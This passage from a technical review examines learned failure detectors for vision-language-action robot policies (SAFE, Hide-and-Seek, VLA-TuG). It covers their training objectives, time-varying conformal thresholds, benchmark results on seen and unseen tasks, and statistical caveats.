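The reason for the resemblance is less clear. Gu and colleagues conclude that VLAs have high-level knowledge of success and failure that is general across tasks. But most of π0-FAST's failures on these tasks also look alike to an observer, with unstable actions and the arm swinging into odd positions, often out of the camera's view. Images of a table without the arm are similar whatever the instruction, so features computed from them probably are too. The plots for other policies fit this simpler explanation. OpenVLA tends to freeze or shake mid-task, and its failures form many small clumps with no common zone. On a physical robot, π0-FAST's successes and failures overlap, which Gu and colleagues attribute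 to more varied tasks whose failures have no single meaning.

Features can still be useful even if they overlap in the plot. t-SNE preserves small distances better than large ones, so two groups that are easy to separate in the full space can overlap when plotted. SAFE works on OpenVLA, even though OpenVLA's features form scattered clumps. The plot also includes all the tasks at once, so it cannot show whether a boundary learned on some tasks would hold on the others. Checking that requires a test on tasks kept out of training.

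### From features to a score

SAFE takes its features from the VLA's last layer, which usually produces several vectors per time step. OpenVLA and π0-FAST produce one for each action token. π0 refines random noise into a sequence of future actions, so it produces one for each future action in each round of refinement. SAFE reduces these vectors to a single vector $e_t$ by taking the first, the last, the average, or the first and last concatenated. Gu and colleagues tried these options for each policy and kept the one with the best AUROC on held-out rollouts of the seen tasks.

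Each rollout $i$ has one label, $y_i=1$ for failure and $y_i=0$ for success, and every time step in the rollout inherits it.

SAFE comes in two versions. SAFE-MLP uses a multilayer perceptron, a plain network of two layers, written $g$ below. It scores each time step separately, the function $\sigma$ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the running sum:

$$s_t=\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\sigma(g(e_\tau)).$$

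After $t$ steps the sum can be at most $t$. The loss pushes it toward that maximum in failed rollouts and toward zero in successful ones:

$$L_{\text{MLP}}=\sum_i\Big[y_i\sum_t(t-s_t^i)+(1-y_i)\sum_t s_t^i\Big].$$

This loss gives early steps the most weight. The output at step 1 is part of every running sum, so in a 100-step rollout it counts 100 times, while the output at step 100 counts once. That encourages early alarms, but a rollout that ends in failure is most likely to be going well in its early steps. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, object to applying the uniform label to steps after the mistake, because those steps teach a probe to recognise a rollout that has already failed rather than one that is about to fail.

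The loss is also linear in each output. It is therefore lowest when the network outputs exactly 1 for feature vectors that occur more often in failed rollouts than in successful ones, and exactly 0 for those that occur more often in successful rollouts. This pushes the output at each step toward 0 or 1, and the running sum toward a count of the steps scored 1. In practice, the network's small size and a penalty on large weights keep many outputs somewhere in between.

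SAFE-LSTM uses a long short-term memory network, which carries information from one step to the next. It can respond to a sequence, such as a gripper that closes and then lifts with nothing in it, where SAFE-MLP scores each moment without reference to the others. Its score $s_t$ is already between 0 and 1, and it trains with the usual cross-entropy loss:

$$L_{\text{LSTM}}=-\sum_i\sum_t\Big[y_i\log s_t^i+(1-y_i)\log(1-s_t^i)\Big].$$

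This loss is lowest when $s_t$ equals the share of rollouts with the same history that end in failure. The score can fall if the robot recovers, whereas SAFE-MLP's running sum can only rise or level off. In both versions, Gu and colleagues weight failures and successes so that the rarer outcome counts as much as the more common one.

Both detectors are much smaller than the VLA. Training typically takes less than a minute on one graphics processor. At run time, SAFE adds less than 1 ms per step, under 1 per cent of the time π0 or π0-FAST takes to produce its actions.

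### A threshold that changes over time

The running sum rises even when the robot is doing well. A constant threshold would have to be higher than the final scores of successful rollouts, so the score of a robot that failed early would take a long time to reach it. SAFE instead uses a threshold that varies over time, set with functional conformal prediction, which extends conformal prediction from single numbers to whole curves. Gu and colleagues calibrated the threshold on held-out successful rollouts of the seen tasks.

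Some of these rollouts supply two curves: the average score $\mu_t$ of a success at each step, and a scale $h_t$ for how much successes normally vary there. Each remaining rollout $j$ then gives one number, its largest excess over the average in units of that scale:

$$r_j=\max_t\frac{s_t^j-\mu_t}{h_t}.$$

The same ranking rule used for single scores then gives a cutoff $q$ from the sorted values of $r_j$, and the threshold at step $t$ is $\delta_t=\mu_t+q\,h_t$. If a new successful rollout comes from the same source, the chance that it crosses the threshold at any point is at most the chosen limit $\alpha$.

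Here is an invented example with $q=2$, in which the gripper misses the object at step 4.

| Step | Average success $\mu_t$ | Scale $h_t$ | Threshold $\delta_t$ | Step score | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
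| 6 | 1.1 | 0.45 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 2.9 |

The alarm sounds at step 5, when the sum reaches 2.0 and passes the threshold of 1.7. A constant threshold of 2.0 would have delayed the alarm to step 6. A successful rollout with step scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 ends at 1.3 and never triggers the alarm, because the brief rise in its scores is too small to push the sum past the threshold.

However, a running sum accumulates small errors on new tasks. If an unfamiliar scene adds 0.05 to every step score while the robot is doing fine, the sum is 10 points too high after 200 steps, and a threshold set on the seen tasks isn't adjusted for this error.

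Gu and colleagues measured how often successful rollouts of unseen tasks set off the alarm. This false-positive rate stayed close to the chosen limit, $\alpha$, in two of their five tests and exceeded it in the other three. The competing methods did not keep to the limit consistently either. Podolinsky and colleagues found a similar problem with their comparison detectors, which met their false-alarm target on unseen tasks in at most 21 per cent of the runs that had passed calibration. On a new task, $\alpha$ therefore works more like a sensitivity setting than a guaranteed limit on false alarms.

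### What the training data cost

Three of the tests use LIBERO-10, a suite of ten simulated household tasks and the most varied of the four LIBERO suites. OpenVLA, π0-FAST and π0 each attempted every task 50 times. Seven tasks were seen, meaning the detector trained on rollouts from them, and three were unseen. For each model, the seen tasks produced 350 rollouts, of which 210 were used for training and 140 for setting the threshold and scoring the detector on seen tasks. The 150 rollouts from the unseen tasks were used to test it on new tasks.

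These numbers are small, and a good policy produces few failures to learn from. π0 succeeded in 85.2 per cent of its attempts, so its 500 rollouts contain only about 74 failures, of which around 31 would fall in a typical training set. OpenVLA and π0-FAST succeeded in only 53.7 and 60.2 per cent of attempts, so they provided more failures for training.

The fourth test uses SimplerEnv, which simulates two robots, the Google Robot and the WidowX arm. Each has four tasks, three seen and one unseen, with 100 rollouts per task. The policy is a re-implementation of π0, here called π0*. Gu and colleagues dropped another task, picking up a Coke can, because π0* succeeded at it 98 per cent of the time, so there were hardly any failures to detect.

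The fifth test used a physical Franka arm running π0-FAST on 13 tasks, ten seen and three unseen, ranging from closing a door to unfolding a cloth. Gu and colleagues collected 30 successful and 30 failed rollouts for each task, or 780 in total. Each rollout lasted 200 to 500 time steps, and together they contain 288,000.

Collecting equal numbers of successes and failures takes more attempts as robots improve. A policy that succeeds half the time needs about 60 attempts to yield 30 of each, but one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time needs about 150. Some failures also break things. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) makes this point against SAFE's approach, and adds that the recorded failures may not cover those that arise under new conditions. Collecting the data for a multitask detector is worthwhile only if the detector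 works on enough tasks beyond the ones its developers recorded. Other researchers can avoid some of this work because Gu and colleagues have released the Franka rollouts and a second set from OpenVLA on a physical WidowX.

### Results on seen and unseen tasks

The table gives AUROC in hundredths, so guessing would score 50. A rollout's score is the highest value it reached. LIBERO stops a rollout as soon as it succeeds, so Gu and colleagues scored all LIBERO rollouts of a task over the same number of steps so that length alone would not reveal which ones failed.

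| Policy and test | SAFE-MLP, seen | SAFE-MLP, unseen | SAFE-LSTM, seen | SAFE-LSTM, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 72.7 | 73.5 | 70.2 | 72.5 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 90.1 | 80.4 | 93.0 | 84.5 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 73.5 | 73.3 | 77.0 | 71.1 |
| π0*, SimplerEnv | 89.5 | 84.8 | 88.9 | 80.1 |
| Average in simulation | 81.4 | 78.0 | 82.3 | 77.0 |
| π0-FAST, physical Franka | 86.8 | 64.2 | 77.3 | 58.7 |

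In simulation, SAFE-MLP scores 3.4 points lower on average on new tasks than on seen ones. The true drop may be a little smaller, because Gu and colleagues chose each detector's settings using the same rollouts that provide the seen-task scores, which inflates those scores.

On the physical robot, SAFE-MLP loses 22.6 points. Its score of 64.2 is better than guessing but a weak basis for stopping a robot.

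The choice of tasks probably explains part of this difference. All four WidowX tasks involve picking up an object and placing it somewhere (a carrot on a plate, a spoon on a towel), so whichever one is unseen, the detector has already been trained on similar movements. On the Google Robot, opening and closing a drawer are separate tasks. The Franka set includes pressing a button, unfolding a cloth and standing a cup upright, which don't closely resemble any of the other tasks. When one of these is unseen, the detector has to handle a new skill as well as a new task. The published averages don't separate new skills from new tasks that use familiar skills, and physical rollouts are noisier than simulated ones, so it is hard to say how much each factor contributes.

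### Where simpler methods tie or win

Gu and colleagues compared SAFE with many other detectors. This table gives a selection of AUROC scores on unseen tasks, again in hundredths.

| Method | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π0-FAST, LIBERO | π0, LIBERO | π0*, SimplerEnv | π0-FAST, Franka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 73.5 | 80.4 | 73.3 | 84.8 | 64.2 |
| Nearest neighbours (cosine) | 69.5 | 84.6 | 70.3 | 71.3 | 59.5 |
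| Variance of sampled actions | 65.4 | 74.5 | 75.2 | 67.9 | – |
| STAC | – | 85.3 | 47.9 | 62.2 | – |
| RND | 46.9 | 81.6 | 69.4 | 65.9 | 45.8 |
| LogpZO | 52.9 | 83.1 | 73.2 | 74.7 | 52.2 |

The nearest-neighbour method stores the features of every training rollout instead of training a network. For each new time step, it subtracts the distance to the closest failed examples from the distance to the closest successful ones. It averages 81.3 on seen tasks in simulation, practically the same as SAFE-MLP, but falls to 73.9 on unseen tasks, where SAFE-MLP averages 78.0. So most of the information about seen tasks is already in the features, and training a network helps mainly on unseen tasks, where the closest stored examples come from different scenes.

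Two of the methods use actions instead of features. One samples several actions from the VLA at the same moment and measures how much they disagree. This was the best method on unseen tasks for π0, and nearly all of its signal came from the command that opens and closes the gripper, which scored 75.2 on its own. The method needs no labelled failures, except perhaps for tuning.

The other, STAC, comes from *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024). Many VLAs plan a short sequence of actions, carry out part of it and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. STAC measures how much the plans disagree where they overlap. It had the highest score for π0-FAST but was no better than guessing for π0. The 2024 system used STAC to detect erratic behaviour and a VLM to detect policies that steadily do the wrong thing. π0-FAST typically fails erratically, which may be why STAC does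 so well on it.

Sampling ten actions instead of one makes π0 take 1.52 times as long and π0-FAST 2.21 times as long, and Gu and colleagues did not try it on the physical robot. They also gave STAC ten samples, whereas its inventors used 256, so its scores here could be somewhat low.

RND and LogpZO began as out-of-distribution detectors. RND trains one network to imitate another whose weights are random and fixed. The imitation gets worse on unfamiliar inputs, so its error measures how unfamiliar an input is. LogpZO learns to transform familiar features into simple random noise and flags features that the transformation does not turn into such noise. Both originally learned from successful rollouts alone. To make the comparison fairer, Gu and colleagues trained two copies of each detector, one on successes and one on failures, and used the difference between their scores.

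Averaged over the simulated tests, RND drops from 74.6 on seen tasks to 65.9 on unseen ones, and LogpZO from 79.7 to 71.0. These drops are more than twice as large as SAFE-MLP's. On the Franka arm, both end up near 50. This may be because both copies make large errors on a new task, so the difference between those errors carries little information about the outcome. The exception is π0-FAST in LIBERO, where both methods beat SAFE-MLP on unseen tasks. That policy also has the clear failure zone, and any reasonable description of such a zone is probably good enough.

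### How much ten tasks can establish

The simulated scores are averages over three random divisions of the tasks into seen and unseen. When each division holds out three of ten tasks, the three divisions together hold out between six and seven different tasks on average, and at most nine. In SimplerEnv, each division holds out one task of four, so the same task can easily be held out twice.

One of the weaker methods compared with SAFE uses the entropy of π0-FAST's output tokens, a measure of the model's uncertainty. It scored 46.7 on seen tasks and 63.0 on unseen ones. Because it has no training and only one setting to choose, it has little reason to do better on one group than on the other. The 16-point difference must come almost entirely from which tasks and rollouts landed in each group, and it is much larger than the 3.4 points that SAFE-MLP loses on unseen tasks.

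The scores also vary widely between divisions. For SAFE-MLP on unseen tasks, the standard deviation is 5.4 points with OpenVLA and 11.9 with π0. If the three divisions were independent samples, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the π0 figure would run from about 44 to beyond 100. Gu and colleagues reasonably attribute the variation to failures being easier to detect in some tasks than in others. A different choice of ten tasks could therefore have given a noticeably different average.

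Comparisons between methods are somewhat safer, since an awkward division affects all of them, but SAFE-MLP's lead depends heavily on one test. On unseen tasks in simulation, it beats nearest neighbours by an average of 4.1 points. The lead is 13.5 points in SimplerEnv and averages 0.9 across the three LIBERO tests. There is good evidence that SAFE can rank rollouts of similar new tasks better than chance, because it does so for every policy, but much weaker evidence that it generalises better than nearest neighbours.

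Holding out each task in turn would use the same rollouts more efficiently and give a steadier estimate. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) do this with OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial, another suite of ten tasks, under disturbances such as a moved camera or altered lighting. They retrained SAFE on nine tasks at a time. A logistic regression that combines features with simple statistics of the robot's movements reached an AUROC of 0.85 after 60 actions, higher than SAFE-MLP's. But every task in that suite asks the robot to put a black bowl on a plate, and only the bowl's starting place changes, so this tests an easier kind of generalisation.

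### What sets off the alarm

Gu and colleagues watched videos of the failed rollouts and marked by hand when each failure began. In one division, with $\alpha$ set to 15 per cent, SAFE-MLP often raised the alarm before the marked time. For π0-FAST in LIBERO, it flagged 40 per cent of the failures after one time step.

At that point the arm has hardly moved and cannot have missed a grasp. The detector must be responding to the opening scene, the instruction or the movement the VLA is about to make, and has presumably learned that some starting situations often lead to failure. Such a warning may be useful, but it is a forecast of difficulty and cannot be caused by a hallucination that has not happened yet.

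The failure times marked by humans are also late by design. When a robot froze or kept missing an object, the annotators waited a few seconds, or a few more attempts, before they recorded a failure. If a rollout looked fine until time ran out, they marked the failure at the end. Detecting a failure before the marked time is therefore easier than detecting the first visible mistake.

Other alarms coincide with a mistake, and a few of those mistakes are what Lee and colleagues call state hallucination. In two examples from unseen tasks, OpenVLA and π0* miss the grasp but carry on to the placing movement with an empty gripper, and SAFE-LSTM's score crosses the threshold. The *SAFE* project page also shows more ordinary failures, such as a robot getting stuck while picking up a can of alphabet soup and another knocking over the tomato sauce. In successful rollouts on the Franka arm, the score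 stops rising once the task is done. These examples show that the alarm can respond to a hallucination, but not how often it does.

### Between robots, and from simulation to reality

Gu and colleagues say it is unclear how well detectors like theirs would transfer between robots or from simulation to a physical robot. The SimplerEnv score covers two robots but doesn't measure transfer between them. π0* has separately trained weights for each robot, with different internal features, so they trained a separate detector for each one and averaged the results.

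*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati et al., 2026) later tested SAFE under harsher conditions on a Franka arm, with clutter, changed lighting, new objects and reworded instructions. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. Averaged over nine thresholds, SAFE's F1 score was 0.41 with π0 and 0.75 with π0-FAST. A detector that always sounds the alarm would have scored 0.73 and 0.77.

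A constant alarm gets a high F1 score when most rollouts fail, as they did here. SAFE also had fewer than 50 rollouts to train on, whereas Gu and colleagues had ten tasks with 60 rollouts each. With these caveats, a threshold set on undisturbed rollouts was of little use on disturbed ones. Rajaprakash and colleagues then added rollouts with extra objects and paraphrased instructions to both the training and calibration sets. This raised the scores to 0.54 and 0.81, so the detector now beat the constant alarm with π0-FAST but not with π0.

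They also trained a probe entirely in simulation and used physical rollouts only to set its threshold. This probe detected failures on the Franka arm better than one trained and calibrated on physical rollouts alone. However, the simulated training sets contain more than 500 rollouts and the physical ones fewer than 80, so the advantage may come from the larger amount of data. Developers would still have to run the real robot to set the threshold, in conditions close to those of its intended use.

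## Hide-and-Seek: locating the failure from one label per rollout

SAFE copies the label of a failed rollout to every step in it. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses one label per rollout, but its training method infers which steps the label should apply to. Like SAFE, the detector uses a VLA's internal features. Its reported accuracy is also for detecting task failure, not hallucination.

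### How many steps get the wrong label

Suppose a robot has to put a carrot in a bowl. It grasps the carrot properly and carries it across the table, but drops it beside the bowl. If every step gets the rollout's label, the good grasp counts as failure. Successful rollouts contain much the same grasp, labelled as success, so the detector trains on nearly identical features with opposite labels.

In LIBERO-10, the mistake came on average 40 per cent of the way through OpenVLA's failed rollouts and 48 per cent of the way through π0's. A failure label copied to every step gets that share of steps wrong, and the share depends heavily on when the rollout ends. A failed rollout in simulation usually continues until time runs out, which adds many steps after the mistake. If an operator stopped the robot soon after the mistake, the copied label could be wrong for most of the steps. Ahmed, Nag and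 colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, leave the steps before the onset of failure out of training. They set the onset by rule, at the point where the robot drops the object for the last time or falls behind the usual pace of successful rollouts, whichever comes first.

Copying a rollout's label to every step is defensible if the score is a forecast of how the rollout will end, because an early step from a failed rollout is then evidence of failure to come, even if the robot was still doing well. The label is wrong only if the score is supposed to show when the robot went wrong. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also copies the label, yet on unseen tasks its detector beat SAFE-MLP by an average of 9 points in AUROC over the first quarter of each rollout. The detector relies mainly on two numbers, the disagreement between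 consecutive action plans and the size of the planned movements. With so little input, it may have less opportunity to memorise the scenes in which failures happened.

Marking the onset by hand avoids the problem but takes a lot of work. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, inspected 1,500 rollouts frame by frame to train and test their detector. To show how developers could reduce this work, they first trained it on automatically flagged signs of trouble, such as frozen or erratic movement, and then on hand-marked onsets for only the 15 per cent of rollouts it was least certain about.

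On unseen tasks with π0, one version of Hide-and-Seek reached an AUROC of 0.818 for whole rollouts, against 0.677 for SAFE-MLP. With OpenVLA it scored 0.503, no better than guessing. A similar network trained only on the same number of hand-marked rollouts reached 0.586 with π0, so a few precise labels worked less well than many imprecise ones. Podolinsky and colleagues also mark when failures begin, but they use these marks to train only on the steps before the failure.

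### Two training objectives

Hide-and-Seek adapts a method from video surveillance. In *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos*, Sultani, Chen and Shah (2018) worked with videos labelled only as normal or anomalous, without the time at which the anomaly, such as a robbery or road accident, occurred. They used multiple-instance learning, which treats each video as a bag of short segments and assumes that at least one segment in an anomalous video is anomalous. Their loss compares the highest-scoring segment of an anomalous video with the highest-scoring segment of a normal one.

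Park and colleagues do the same with rollouts. Let $s_t^f$ and $s_t^s$ be the scores, between 0 and 1, at step $t$ of a failed and a successful rollout. For each pair of rollouts, the first objective is to minimise

$$L_{\text{inter}}=\max\left(0,\;m_r-\max_t s_t^f+\max_t s_t^s\right).$$

The margin $m_r$ sets how far apart the two peaks should be. Training raises the peak of the failed rollout, which is the best candidate for the mistake, and lowers the peak of the successful rollout, which is the moment that looks most like a mistake, perhaps a hesitation from which the robot recovered.

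Early in training, the highest-scoring step of a failed rollout can be anywhere. If it is an ordinary reach, raising its score also raises the scores of similar reaches in successful rollouts, and the loss pushes these back down. Over many pairs of failed and successful rollouts, a step can keep a high score only if successful rollouts contain nothing much like it. This is true of a missed grasp, but also of an awkward starting position that usually leads to failure, so the objective does not guarantee that the highest-scoring step is the mistake.

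The second objective concerns the steps around the mistake. It takes the sharpest rise in the failed rollout's score as the onset, $t_{\text{on}}=\arg\max_t(s_t^f-s_{t-1}^f)$, and compares the average score from there on with the average before it:

$$L_{\text{intra}}=\max\left(0,\;m_o-\operatorname*{mean}_{t\ge t_{\text{on}}}s_t^f+\operatorname*{mean}_{t<t_{\text{on}}}s_t^f\right).$$

Take an invented pair of five-step rollouts. In the failed one, the gripper misses the carrot at step 4.

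| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed rollout | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Successful rollout | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The peaks are 0.8 and 0.5. Park and colleagues set the margin to 1.0, so the first loss is 1.0 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.7. Training directly raises the 0.8 and lowers the 0.5, while the other eight scores change only because the same network produces them.

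The score rises most sharply from 0.3 to 0.8, so the inferred onset is step 4. The average score is 0.6 from step 4 on and 0.2 before it, a gap of 0.4. With the margin used for π0, $m_o=0.5$, the second loss is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Minimising this loss raises the scores at steps 4 and 5 and lowers those at steps 1 to 3. This corrects step 5, where the score has fallen back to 0.4 although the robot is still failing. Copying the rollout's failure label to every step would have raised all five scores.

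The total loss is $L_{\text{inter}}+\lambda L_{\text{intra}}$. For π0, $\lambda$ is 0.005, which gives a total of 0.7005 here, so the second objective changes the loss only slightly. Training omits $L_{\text{intra}}$ for the first 50 of 300 passes through the data, because the sharpest rise in the scores is not very informative until the first objective has trained them.

With a margin of 1.0, the first loss can never reach zero, because the scores lie strictly between 0 and 1. For every pair, it equals one plus the successful peak minus the failed peak. When this is summed over all the pairs in a batch, the direction and strength of the push on each peak don't depend on the other rollouts' scores, so the method gains nothing from comparing rollouts at this setting. The difference from copied labels is that the first objective trains only the peaks.

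The detector is a small LSTM that takes features averaged over groups of four to eight steps. It trains in about five minutes on one GPU. Park and colleagues trigger the alarm using the same kind of time-varying conformal threshold as SAFE.

### Results on seen and unseen tasks

In simulation, Park and colleagues tested OpenVLA and π0 on LIBERO-10, and π0.5 on ten tasks from VLABench, another set of manipulation tasks. In each case, seven tasks were seen and three were unseen. There were 210 rollouts for training and 150 from the unseen tasks for testing.

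Hide-and-Seek also runs π0.5 on a physical xArm 6 robot, with four cube tasks and four toy-kitchen tasks. Three tasks in each group were seen and one was unseen, with only 72 rollouts for training. The robot's failures came from the policy's own mistakes, not from anyone disturbing the scene.

The table gives balanced accuracy, averaged over false-alarm limits of 15, 20 and 25 per cent.

| Policy and test | Hide-and-Seek, seen | Hide-and-Seek, unseen | SAFE-MLP, seen | SAFE-MLP, unseen |
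|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.852 | 0.834 | 0.823 | 0.775 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.885 | 0.892 | 0.870 | 0.801 |
| π0.5, VLABench | 0.856 | 0.713 | 0.788 | 0.641 |
| π0.5, physical cubes | 0.966 | 0.914 | 0.992 | 0.797 |
| π0.5, physical kitchen | 0.968 | 0.972 | 0.784 | 0.878 |

At 0.834, the detector would catch about 87 per cent of failures if it raised false alarms in 20 per cent of successful rollouts. That is useful if an alarm makes the robot pause and check, but it means too many interruptions if each alarm calls a person.

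Hide-and-Seek is ahead on unseen tasks in all five tests, which is better evidence of an advantage than the size of any one lead. Each simulation result is an average over three random seeds, each with a different division of the tasks. For OpenVLA on unseen tasks, the standard deviation between seeds is 0.036 for Hide-and-Seek and 0.062 for SAFE-MLP, about as large as the difference between their averages. If the three divisions were independent samples, a 95 per cent confidence interval for Hide-and-Seek's average of 0.834 would run from about 0.75 to 0.92. But the divisions all draw on the same ten tasks, so even this interval is a poor guide to performance on other tasks.

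The cube tasks show the sharpest contrast. SAFE-MLP scored 0.992 on the seen tasks and almost 20 points lower on the unseen ones, while Hide-and-Seek dropped by five points. SAFE-MLP seems to have learned details of the training tasks. In the kitchen, however, it scored nine points higher on unseen tasks than on seen ones, which must reflect which tasks and rollouts ended up in each group rather than generalisation.

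The physical test sets are very small. The unseen cube test has 40 rollouts, about 15 of which would be failures if the overall failure rate applied. Missing one more failure lowers balanced accuracy by about three points, so Hide-and-Seek's lead of 11.7 points amounts to roughly four failures in a test of that size. Park and colleagues do not report how much these results vary between seeds.

The physical tasks are also closely related. In three of the cube tasks, the robot puts a yellow cube, a green cube, or a blue and a green cube in a container, and in the fourth it puts a red cube on top of a blue one. In three of the kitchen tasks, it puts a carrot, a toy duck or both in a bowl, and the fourth adds a last step of moving the bowl to a plate. A detector trained on three tasks from either group has usually seen most of the movements in the fourth, so good scores show generalisation to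 similar tasks but not to new skills.

### Why VLABench is harder

On VLABench, Hide-and-Seek does as well on seen tasks as it does on LIBERO-10, but loses 14 points on unseen tasks. SAFE-MLP and SAFE-LSTM also lose about 14 points each. The features therefore contain a usable signal of failure, but the detectors have difficulty applying it to other tasks.

Park and colleagues do not test why. π0.5 succeeds in only 40 per cent of its attempts on VLABench, so a shortage of failures can't be the explanation. The likeliest cause is that the tasks, which they describe as diverse, have less in common, so mistakes on unseen tasks would look less like those in training. Park and colleagues also note that some failures are perceptual and may not show up fully in features taken from the part of the model that produces actions. A robot that smoothly picks up the wrong object could be an example. Results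 broken down by task or type of mistake would help to distinguish these explanations, but the published scores are averages. The policy also differs from those in the LIBERO tests, but Hide-and-Seek did well with π0.5 on the physical robot.

Hide-and-Seek's lead on these tasks also depends on which method it is compared with. It scored 0.713, clearly above SAFE-MLP's 0.641 but close to the nearest-neighbour method's 0.704. With standard deviations of 0.035 for Hide-and-Seek and 0.072 for nearest neighbours, there is no real evidence of a difference between the two. Nearest neighbours scored only 0.535 on seen VLABench tasks, another sign that the results depend heavily on how the tasks are divided.

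### Where the improvement comes from

Park and colleagues trained several variants of the detector on LIBERO-10. The table gives balanced accuracy averaged over seen and unseen tasks. The row for an LSTM with copied labels is calculated from the published differences, and the SAFE-MLP row is calculated from its scores above.

| Detector | OpenVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, both objectives | 0.843 | 0.888 |
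| LSTM, first objective only | 0.825 | 0.856 |
| LSTM, second objective only | 0.579 | 0.601 |
| LSTM, copied labels | 0.649 | 0.702 |
| MLP, both objectives | 0.765 | 0.743 |
| SAFE-MLP, copied labels | 0.799 | 0.836 |

Replacing copied labels with the two objectives improves the LSTM by 19.4 points with OpenVLA and 18.6 with π0. This is the clearest evidence that copied labels hurt performance, because the network, features and other settings stay the same. The first objective provides most of the gain. The second adds two or three points but is nearly useless alone, because it then has to infer the failure's onset from scores that no other objective has trained.

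However, a developer would gain less than 19 points in practice, because SAFE-MLP also trains on copied labels and Hide-and-Seek beats it by only four to five points. When a plain MLP replaces the LSTM, the new objectives do worse than SAFE-MLP. That comparison is a little unfair, because SAFE-MLP adds up its scores over time, which gives it a simple form of memory that the plain MLP lacks. Still, the results support using the new objectives with an LSTM, but not with every detector. An LSTM can probably use the history of a rollout to recognise individual training examples, so wrong labels would harm it more.

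For π0, the threshold matters as much as the labels. On unseen tasks, Hide-and-Seek's balanced accuracy falls from 0.892 to 0.703 if the conformal threshold is constant instead of varying over time. With OpenVLA it barely changes, from 0.834 to 0.833. All the accuracy measures that Park and colleagues report depend on a threshold, so they combine how well the scores rank rollouts with how well the threshold suits those scores. AUROC would have measured the ranking separately.

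Park and colleagues also used the score to choose the robot's actions. At each decision, they sampled several candidate plans from π0 and carried out the one with the lowest failure score. This raised the success rate on held-out LIBERO-10 rollouts from 83.4 to 87.4 per cent. This small improvement suggests that the score depends on the proposed action as well as the difficulty of the scene.

### Does it find the right moment?

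To check the inferred onset, Park and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the full video of each failed rollout and asked for the first frame showing an irreversible or uncorrected mistake. For OpenVLA, GPT-5.2 placed the onset 0.401 of the way through the rollout on average, and the sharpest rise in the detector's score came at 0.417. For π0, the averages were 0.478 and 0.470. These averages agree closely, even though the detector had received no information about timing. They don't show that the onsets match in individual rollouts, however, because early and late errors could cancel out.

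The annotations seem reasonable. Four researchers reviewed 76 of them and agreed with GPT-5.2 in 90.7 per cent of their ratings. The researchers judged an onset already marked on the video and could accept small offsets, which is easier than choosing the onset independently.

Training with GPT-5.2's onsets instead of the inferred ones raised balanced accuracy on unseen tasks only from 0.834 to 0.836 for OpenVLA. For π0, it rose from 0.892 to 0.924 on unseen tasks but fell from 0.885 to 0.853 on seen ones. The inferred onsets are therefore good enough for training, though the test is weak because the objective that uses them contributes little to the result.

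On unseen tasks, Hide-and-Seek flagged the failures it caught slightly before their annotated onset, by an average of 2 per cent of the rollout's length with OpenVLA and 5 per cent with π0. SAFE-MLP's alarms came late, by 27 and 5 per cent respectively. Gu and colleagues had often found SAFE-MLP's alarms to be early, but their annotators deliberately marked failures late, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

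Early alarms still make it less clear that the detector locates the failure. Ma and colleagues point out that Hide-and-Seek's main accuracy figures are for whole rollouts, not individual steps. An alarm at any point in a failed rollout counts as a correct detection, even if the robot was doing nothing wrong at the time and made an unrelated mistake much later.

### Comparison with an untrained vision-language model

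A VLM can monitor a robot for failures without any labelled rollouts. Park and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small VLM, the instruction and the camera frames up to the current moment, and asked whether the robot was in a failure state. They repeated this throughout OpenVLA's LIBERO-10 rollouts and counted a rollout as failed if the VLM answered "yes" at any frame.

| Monitor | Balanced accuracy | Time per step |
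|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-Seek | 0.843 | 0.001 s |
| Untrained VLM | 0.712 | 2.343 s |

The difference in speed matters most for a moving robot. In 2.3 seconds, an arm can miss an object, lift an empty gripper and be well on its way to the destination. Hide-and-Seek is fast partly because it only runs a small network on features the VLA has already computed to choose its action.

The accuracy comparison is less even, because Hide-and-Seek had 210 labelled rollouts from the same policy and a threshold calibrated on successful ones, while the VLM had neither. Counting a single "yes" as an alarm also makes false alarms likely in long rollouts. If a VLM had an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly answering "yes" on each frame, it would flag 63 per cent of successful rollouts with 100 frames. Requiring several "yes" answers in a row might have reduced false alarms.

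A developer can use the VLM with a new robot before recording any failures, but Hide-and-Seek needs new labelled rollouts whenever the VLA changes. Each rollout needs only one success-or-failure label.

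## VLA-TuG: tests on new tasks, new combinations and new skills

The tests of SAFE and Hide-and-Seek held out at most three tasks at a time, and how closely those tasks resembled the training tasks was largely due to chance. In November 2026, Podolinsky and colleagues published a larger test with 218 simulated tasks, divided so that the unseen tasks have three levels of similarity to the seen ones. No other test of these detectors grades generalisation so finely. Like SAFE, their detector, VLA-TuG, is a probe on a VLA's internal features. Its labels record whether the task failed, when the failure began and what type it was, so its results concern task failure, not hallucination as such.

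### Three distances from the training tasks

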